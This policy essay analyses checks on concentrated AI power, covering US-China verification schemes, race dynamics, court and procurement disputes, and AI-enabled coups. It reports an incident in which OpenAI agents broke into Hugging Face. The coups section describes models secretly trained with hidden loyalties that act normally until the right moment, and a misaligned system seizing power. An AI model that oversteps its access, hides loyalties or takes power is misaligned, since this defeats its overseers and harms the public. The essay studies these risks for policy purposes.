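Aarne and Petrie describe the mutual veto as a less explosive version of MAIM. They do not expect states to use it often. It is meant to give a lagging state enough leverage to demand that the leader slow down or share its technology. A veto could take effect almost at once, which would remove most of the response lag. But a government could threaten to use it in a dispute over tariffs or Taiwan, and a country that ran its hospitals and banks on AI would be reluctant to give a rival that power.

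All this depends on chips that suspicious governments can trust. One proposed design has two security processors, one from each bloc, and the chip locks if their outputs differ. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of finished chips. If they tested one chip in a thousand, a batch of 1,000 doctored chips would have a 63 per cent chance of being caught, and a batch of 5,000 more than 99 per cent. Sampling would work fairly well against evasion of a training cap, which takes many chips. It would almost certainly miss the single doctored chip that might be enough to steal a model's weights.

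Governments would also have to register existing chips that lack the second processor, and China is building its own supply of chips. Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) reports that Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on chips it designed, and that DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that China's chip industry is probably many years behind. But Aarne and Petrie argue that nobody could leave an agreement suddenly, and their argument is stronger while no country can make frontier chips entirely on its own. By pushing China towards doing so, export controls may make a later agreement harder to enforce.

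A leading state would much rather offer what Aarne and Petrie call a sovereignty guarantee. It would keep its lead but promise not to develop technology that undermined other states' nuclear deterrents, or not to deploy powerful new offensive weapons. Some of this resembles older arms control, such as the former treaty limiting missile defences. But nobody can list in advance every technology that might weaken a deterrent, and by the time an unforeseen one appeared, the lagging state might have fallen too far behind to have much left to bargain with. Aarne and Petrie therefore think lagging states may press for a balance of power guarantee early, while they still have military and economic leverage. They call both kinds of guarantee radical and speculative.

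### Does racing defeat itself?

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman doubt that the leader would lose much by giving balance of power guarantees. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), they argue that the beliefs that motivate a race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have a strong reason to stop the project by force. A system that powerful might also escape its developers' control, and a race leaves less time to prevent this. If the developers did control it, a few people would hold enough power to threaten democracy in the winning country.

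They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back if it were confident that the other would too. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing, whether or not the other holds back. Invented payoffs illustrate the difference.

| One state's choice | Its payoff if the other holds back | Its payoff if the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
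| Race | 3 | 1 |

With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to hold back too. Verification helps because it can raise that estimate. But if racing while the other held back were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be the better choice at any level of trust. Monitoring alone would not change that, so an agreement would need enforced rules or penalties.

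The disagreement is therefore about what a government thinks it would gain by winning. Katzke and Futerman are persuasive about the dangers, but a government might think it could control the technology and that its rivals would not dare to attack. President Donald Trump seems to think that winning alone would be very valuable. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, he told reporters after meeting China's leader, Xi Jinping, in November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's preferred name for AI, short for "super intelligence".

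Some influential people in China also oppose slowing down, for a different reason. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that fears about AI were no reason to restrict its development. sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*, a Russian report of his remarks, adds that he would limit only systems that might go beyond their design or change their own goals. Gao is an adviser, so his view may not be Beijing's, but it suggests that a Chinese government might reject a slowdown even if it trusted the United States to keep to one.

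### Pacing, and what Washington and Beijing have agreed

People in the industry have started to call for slower progress, usually under the name of pacing. A July 2026 letter was titled "Pacing the Frontier", and on 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first of these alone, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it.

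Pacing can reduce a lead even if everyone slows down equally, because the same lag in months becomes a smaller gap in capability. If a follower stayed six months behind while the doubling time rose from four months to eight, the leader's advantage would fall from 2.8 times the follower's capability to 1.7 times. A leader that cares mainly about its advantage therefore has a reason to refuse even a fair slowdown.

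Trump objected along these lines in late September, when he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, objected for a different reason. ETV Bharat reported in September that he saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. A company can delay a product by itself, but if its competitors carry on, it falls behind, and the next delay becomes harder to justify to shareholders.

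Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, is now Zuckerberg's chief AI officer. In an essay published on 22 November, he wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a vastly superior superintelligence. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he called on researchers to depart from the "default path".

The United States and China have meanwhile begun to talk about AI. They held the first round in September, as part of wider trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by Taiwan's UDN. Later that month the two governments announced a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Their announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*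 (2026), are almost identical, except that Washington called the talks a dialogue on super intelligence and Beijing called them a dialogue on AI.

Bessent described the agenda in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in charge of them. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings. A warning channel could help with that, although it would not slow the leading country. If a data centre failed during a tense period, its owner might suspect sabotage, and a quick exchange could stop an accident from becoming a crisis.

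Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. VOA notes that no written statement from the summit contains this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough, though China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting.

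If both armies followed the rule, a faulty system would be less likely to start a war. But a state could keep a person in charge of every missile and still gain a decisive lead in AI. Bessent himself separated the agreement from the race. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports his view that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to stay ahead. Trump told a Fox News correspondent that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations" for safety. He has also rejected "any form of globalist regulation", which would seem to rule out caps or a mutual veto.

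The two governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, and Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Meanwhile, the technology dispute got worse. The latest American chip limits, which also cover computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, came three days before the Shenzhen meeting. On 4 December a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused countries that abuse export controls of creating a "technological iron curtain". The United States is therefore limiting China's growth without accepting any limit on its own, which in Powell's terms makes the coming shift in power larger.

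## Checks inside a country: companies, governments and the public

Inside a country with working courts, the commitment problem is much milder than between states. A growing company can sign a contract or accept a licence, and if it later breaks the terms, a court can fine it or order it to stop. The weaker side needs no army or ally, because the state enforces its claim. But the state may itself be the side growing too strong, and then the weaker side has no higher authority to appeal to.

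### Madison's offices and the Red Queen

James Madison's solution was to divide the state so that its parts would check one another. In *The Federalist 51*, a newspaper essay of February 1788 supporting the proposed American constitution, he argued that each branch of government should have "a will of its own". Members of one branch should have little say in choosing or paying the members of another. Each branch also needs legal powers to resist the others, and its members need selfish reasons to use them, so that a senator who values his own importance will defend the Senate even if he cares little about liberty.

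Madison adjusted the design to the strength of each branch. He expected the legislature to dominate, so he wanted it split into two chambers. The president was weaker and needed some protection, but Madison doubted that an absolute veto was the right kind, because a president might be too timid to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. Dividing power again, between the federal government and the states, gave the people what he called a "double security". The division of offices is fixed, but it works only while the officeholders keep fighting over it, so Madison's design fits both readings of balance, as a fixed configuration and as a continuing process.

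Madison recommended giving each branch the means and motive to resist the others as a security against "a gradual concentration" of power in one branch. The word "gradual" matters because he also wrote that each branch's means of defence must match the danger of attack, and a constitution fixes those means in advance. Suppose a president replaced a million officials with software that obeyed him alone. Congress would have the same ambition and powers as before, but those powers might no longer be enough. Amending the constitution to change them is slow. Franklin Roosevelt broke the custom of serving only two terms when he won a third in November 1940, and the states did not finish ratifying the amendment that made the two-term limit law until February 1951.

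The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson doubt that rival officeholders are enough to check power. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) they retell the story of Gilgamesh, a king so oppressive that the gods create a double, Enkidu, to restrain him. The two fight, then become friends. Rival officeholders can also join forces (Vitalik Buterin has a similar worry about rival forces merging), so Acemoglu and Robinson rely more on society, meaning voters, unions, newspapers and anyone else who can organise. In their view, liberty lasts only where state and society both keep getting stronger. They call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

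In their formal version, state and society are competitors that gain most from extra strength when they are closely matched. In an invented example, society's chance of winning a dispute with the state is 1/(1 + e^d), where *d* is the number of units by which society is weaker. Society adds a unit of strength only if that raises its chance by at least five percentage points.

| Units by which society is weaker | Its chance of winning | Gain from one more unit |
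|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 per cent | 23 points |
| 1 | 27 per cent | 23 points |
| 2 | 12 per cent | 15 points |
| 3 | 5 per cent | 7 points |
| 4 | 2 per cent | 3 points |

Society responds when it is up to three units behind the state, and gives up at four. If the state gains four units one at a time and society matches each gain, the gap never exceeds one unit. If the state gains all four at once, society does nothing. The state can then relax too, which is why Acemoglu and Robinson expect despotic states to end up less capable than states that have had to compete with a strong society.

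The two accounts predict different failures after a sudden gain. On Madison's account, the other branches will resist but may lack the means to do so effectively. On the Red Queen account, people stop resisting once the gap is wide enough, as Brooks and Wohlforth think other states did after 1991. Here too, nobody knows in advance how wide that is.

### Coups that need few people

In March 1920 a group of German officers and officials led by Wolfgang Kapp seized Berlin. Civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, workers went on strike, and he gave up after four days. People who want to seize power have so far needed thousands of others to cooperate, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse.

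Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove the need for many people's cooperation. If AI systems flew the drones, ran the ministries and watched the population, a handful of people could hold power without the cooperation Kapp failed to get. A head of state could openly insist on military systems that obeyed him rather than the law. An executive or a spy could secretly train a model to be loyal to them but behave normally until the right moment. If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, they could pass a hidden loyalty on to the next generation, and armies might buy those systems without knowing about it.

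A small group might also gain a decisive advantage by keeping the best AI systems to itself. It could use millions of copies to plan, hack and persuade while journalists and legislators were still using last year's model. AI companies already hold back some of their strongest models for months. A decisive advantage would require a much bigger gap between what insiders and outsiders can use, but no exotic technology.

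In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar described a quieter route to concentrated power. Americans would keep the vote, but party insiders would choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems. Few people would have jobs, and the candidate who promised the best handouts would win. A small group would decide foreign policy and investment among themselves. She pointed out that existing checks evolved over centuries to work at human speed. She also thinks ordinary people have leverage because they can withhold their labour, and would lose that leverage if AI could do all the work.

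That last step is plausible but far from certain. Pensioners do no paid work, yet elected governments are careful not to offend them. Norway grew rich on oil, which needs few workers, and remained a democracy, although many governments that found oil before they had strong parliaments have had little need to listen to anyone. If institutions are already strong, voters may keep much of their influence even when their labour isn't needed. But in both examples the soldiers and officials are still people, and Hadshar's scenario removes human soldiers and officials too.

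Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train models to refuse to help anyone seize power, to let outsiders look for hidden loyalties, and to guard against tampering by their own senior staff. They want governments to require that military AI obey the law, to buy from several companies, and to let more than one institution use the strongest systems. Hadshar also favours AI tools that help people understand what is going on, because they won't resist a concentration of power they haven't noticed.

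Almost everybody would lose from such a concentration, including most of the present elite and the staff of every AI company except the leading one, so they should combine to stop it. Hadshar accepts that this is a strong objection but doubts that they would manage to coordinate. The six states that Qin conquered had the same reason to combine and mostly failed to do so.

She is less sure what to say about safeguards that only move power around. An audit for hidden loyalties would expose a company planning a coup, but also a well-meaning company that had secretly built in a way to disable its models if the government misused them. Closer government oversight makes it harder for a company to stage a coup but easier for the government to abuse its power.

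There is also some doubt about who would be in charge after a coup. *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025) discusses the threat of people using AI to take power, as opposed to AI systems taking it for themselves. One reader replied to the coup report online that the two are hard to separate, because the plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power and could not easily use people to keep those systems under control. A misaligned system, one with aims its makers did not intend, would then have an excellent opportunity to take power for itself. This risk might deter careful plotters, but they are not the main worry.

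### The company and the state

People who fear that a company will outgrow its government can point to how much companies spend on AI. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Adam Segal reports that American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The federal government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Companies also understand their models better than regulators do, and they could cut off a weaker country's access to those models in a dispute over tax. Segal thinks a company that achieved superintelligence might be able to seize power.

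Spending is a poor measure of this balance, though. A government that spent nothing on AI research could still tax a company, arrest its directors or shut down its data centres. It is more likely to fail because it learns too late that it should act than because it lacks the power to.

Governments can also take over what companies have built. In April 1952 President Harry Truman ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. A later president might seize data centres, or get much of the same benefit through contracts. Segal writes that the Communist Party is clearly in command of China's technology companies, and he counts the stability of that relationship among China's advantages in competing with other states. Party control may well speed up the army's use of AI, but a company that can't refuse the party can't check its power within China.

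He finds no such settled relationship in the United States, citing the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the company's account of how it began. The Defense Department started using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. That September it insisted on access to the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 4 March 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which barred defence contractors from using its products in their work for the department. Segal notes that the armed forces were using Claude to support operations in Iran at the time.

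The Pentagon argues that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. Voters can remove a government, but they have no say over a company's acceptable use policy. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld one of the designations two to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to block work the department considered authorised. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why.

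Anthropic answers that it stated both limits openly, and that the government is punishing it for its opinions about AI safety. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, seeing no supply chain risk in "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). In August, Judge Rita Lin in California had struck down the designation made under the other law, finding that officials wanted to make an example of the company for criticising the government. The D.C. Circuit did not dispute her conclusions, but said that its own case did not depend on motive.

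Each side is worried about a real danger. A company whose software runs inside the armed forces has a power over them that a maker of lorries doesn't. But a government that wanted to read everyone's letters once had to employ many readers, any of whom might object. If software does the reading, its supplier may be one of the few left who can refuse.

Anthropic's refusal, however, has been a fairly weak check on the government. The department lost one supplier and could turn to others, since a different company takes the lead in AI every few weeks. A refusal would be a stronger check if all the leading companies joined in, or if the company refusing were so far ahead that the government could not manage without it. In the second case, the public would have at least as much reason to worry about the company as about the government.

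### Would it help to count AI as a fourth party?

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, think this way of dividing up the problem leaves out an actor. They treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises, because, they argue, AI systems already screen job applicants, decide on loans and trade shares with little human involvement. They do not claim that these systems are conscious or ought to have rights. They trace five forms of power among the four actors: economic, epistemic (power over what people know), narrative, authoritative and physical. From this they derive a system of checks and balances among the four, modelled on federalism and the separation of powers.

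The fourth-actor view does not help much in explaining the Pentagon dispute. Anthropic chose Claude's restrictions and could have chosen differently, so treating Claude as a party would add nothing to the explanation and would let both sides shift blame onto it. An AI system is also a poor counterweight by Madison's standards. Its developer decides how it behaves, pays for its computing power and can replace it, so it has no independent position from which to resist the developer. California law is also at odds with the fourth-actor view. Since January 2026, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026), anyone sued there for harm done with an AI system they developed, modified or used can no longer argue in their defense that the system acted autonomously.

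Treating AI systems as a separate actor works better when they do things nobody intended. In July 2026 a large number of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An account that considered only the ambitions of companies and governments would not have predicted this. The practical remedies still fall on the developer, however. *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026) describes two federal bills, one of which, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. Treating AI systems as a separate actor is therefore a useful reminder to watch them, but it helps much less in deciding who should be held responsible for them.

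### How quickly the law responds

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed a law on the most advanced AI models on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). It requires independent auditors to examine developers' safety practices every year (Edinger 2026, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). The audits begin in 2028, so the public will wait nearly eighteen months or longer for the first one. A lead that doubled every four months could be decisive well before then.

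Illinois followed California and New York, although President Trump had warned the states not to regulate AI. His December 2025 order set up a task force to challenge their laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes another threat, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan federal bill. One clause would bar new obligations on AI developers in three areas, including third-party auditing, and might override the Illinois audits before the first one takes place. In November one of the sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Madison expected the federal and state governments to control each other, and they are doing so, but here the federal government may remove a check on companies.

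Under the White House accord of 29 September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) promised to monitor their models, to have an internal team and an outside auditor test that monitoring, and to have an independent board committee review the results. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord carries no penalties and that no agency supervises it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January. If they meet these deadlines, outside auditors will be at work about a year before Illinois requires any.

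But a company that dislikes its auditor's findings can hire another auditor or leave the accord, so the accord will probably work best on the companies that least need it. Madison did not want one branch of government to depend on another for its pay, and the same worry applies to an auditor paid by the company it audits.

| Check | Example | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Staff refusal | OpenAI's employees reverse the dismissal of Sam Altman, November 2023 | 5 days |
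| Courts | The Supreme Court rules against Truman's seizure of the steel mills, 1952 | 55 days |
| Voluntary audits | Deadline for hiring auditors under the White House accord | 3 months |
| Courts | Judge Lin strikes down one designation of Anthropic, 2026 | About 5 months |
| State law | First audits in Illinois, counted from the governor's signature | At least 18 months, nearly |
| Constitutional amendment | Two-term limit, counted from Roosevelt's third victory | 10 years |

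Courts can evidently act within months, though not always conclusively. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear its case, the government opposed this on 18 November, and the request was still undecided on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems. Courts also have to wait for somebody to sue, and nobody can sue over a hidden loyalty or a secret lead.

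Agencies can use existing laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has opened an investigation of several AI companies, and Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify and hand over documents (*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). The investigation concerns unfair or deceptive practices and harm to consumers, so the FTC may find evidence of a dangerous concentration of power but have little authority to act on it.

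A government can act quickly through procurement because it can change what it buys without a new law. The Pentagon used this power to punish a refusal, but an administration could also use it to demand audits for hidden loyalties or to avoid depending on one supplier. But because the executive controls procurement, it does little to restrain the executive.

Staff can act faster than anyone else. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and the company said it would not renew the contract within about two months of their letter becoming public. In the OpenAI case, staff pressure weakened oversight, because almost the entire staff threatened to leave and defeated the board that was supposed to oversee the company. Employees had leverage in both cases because the company could not replace them, and that leverage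 will shrink as AI does more of the research.

Shared access could also begin within months. Congress, the courts and state auditors could buy the same models the executive uses, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling does not stop the rest of the federal government from buying Claude. An ordinary purchase would not cover unreleased models, where a fast lead is most likely to be hidden. In June Trump ordered a voluntary scheme that lets the government examine frontier models before their public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Congress and the courts would need their own arrangement to see those models as early as the executive does.
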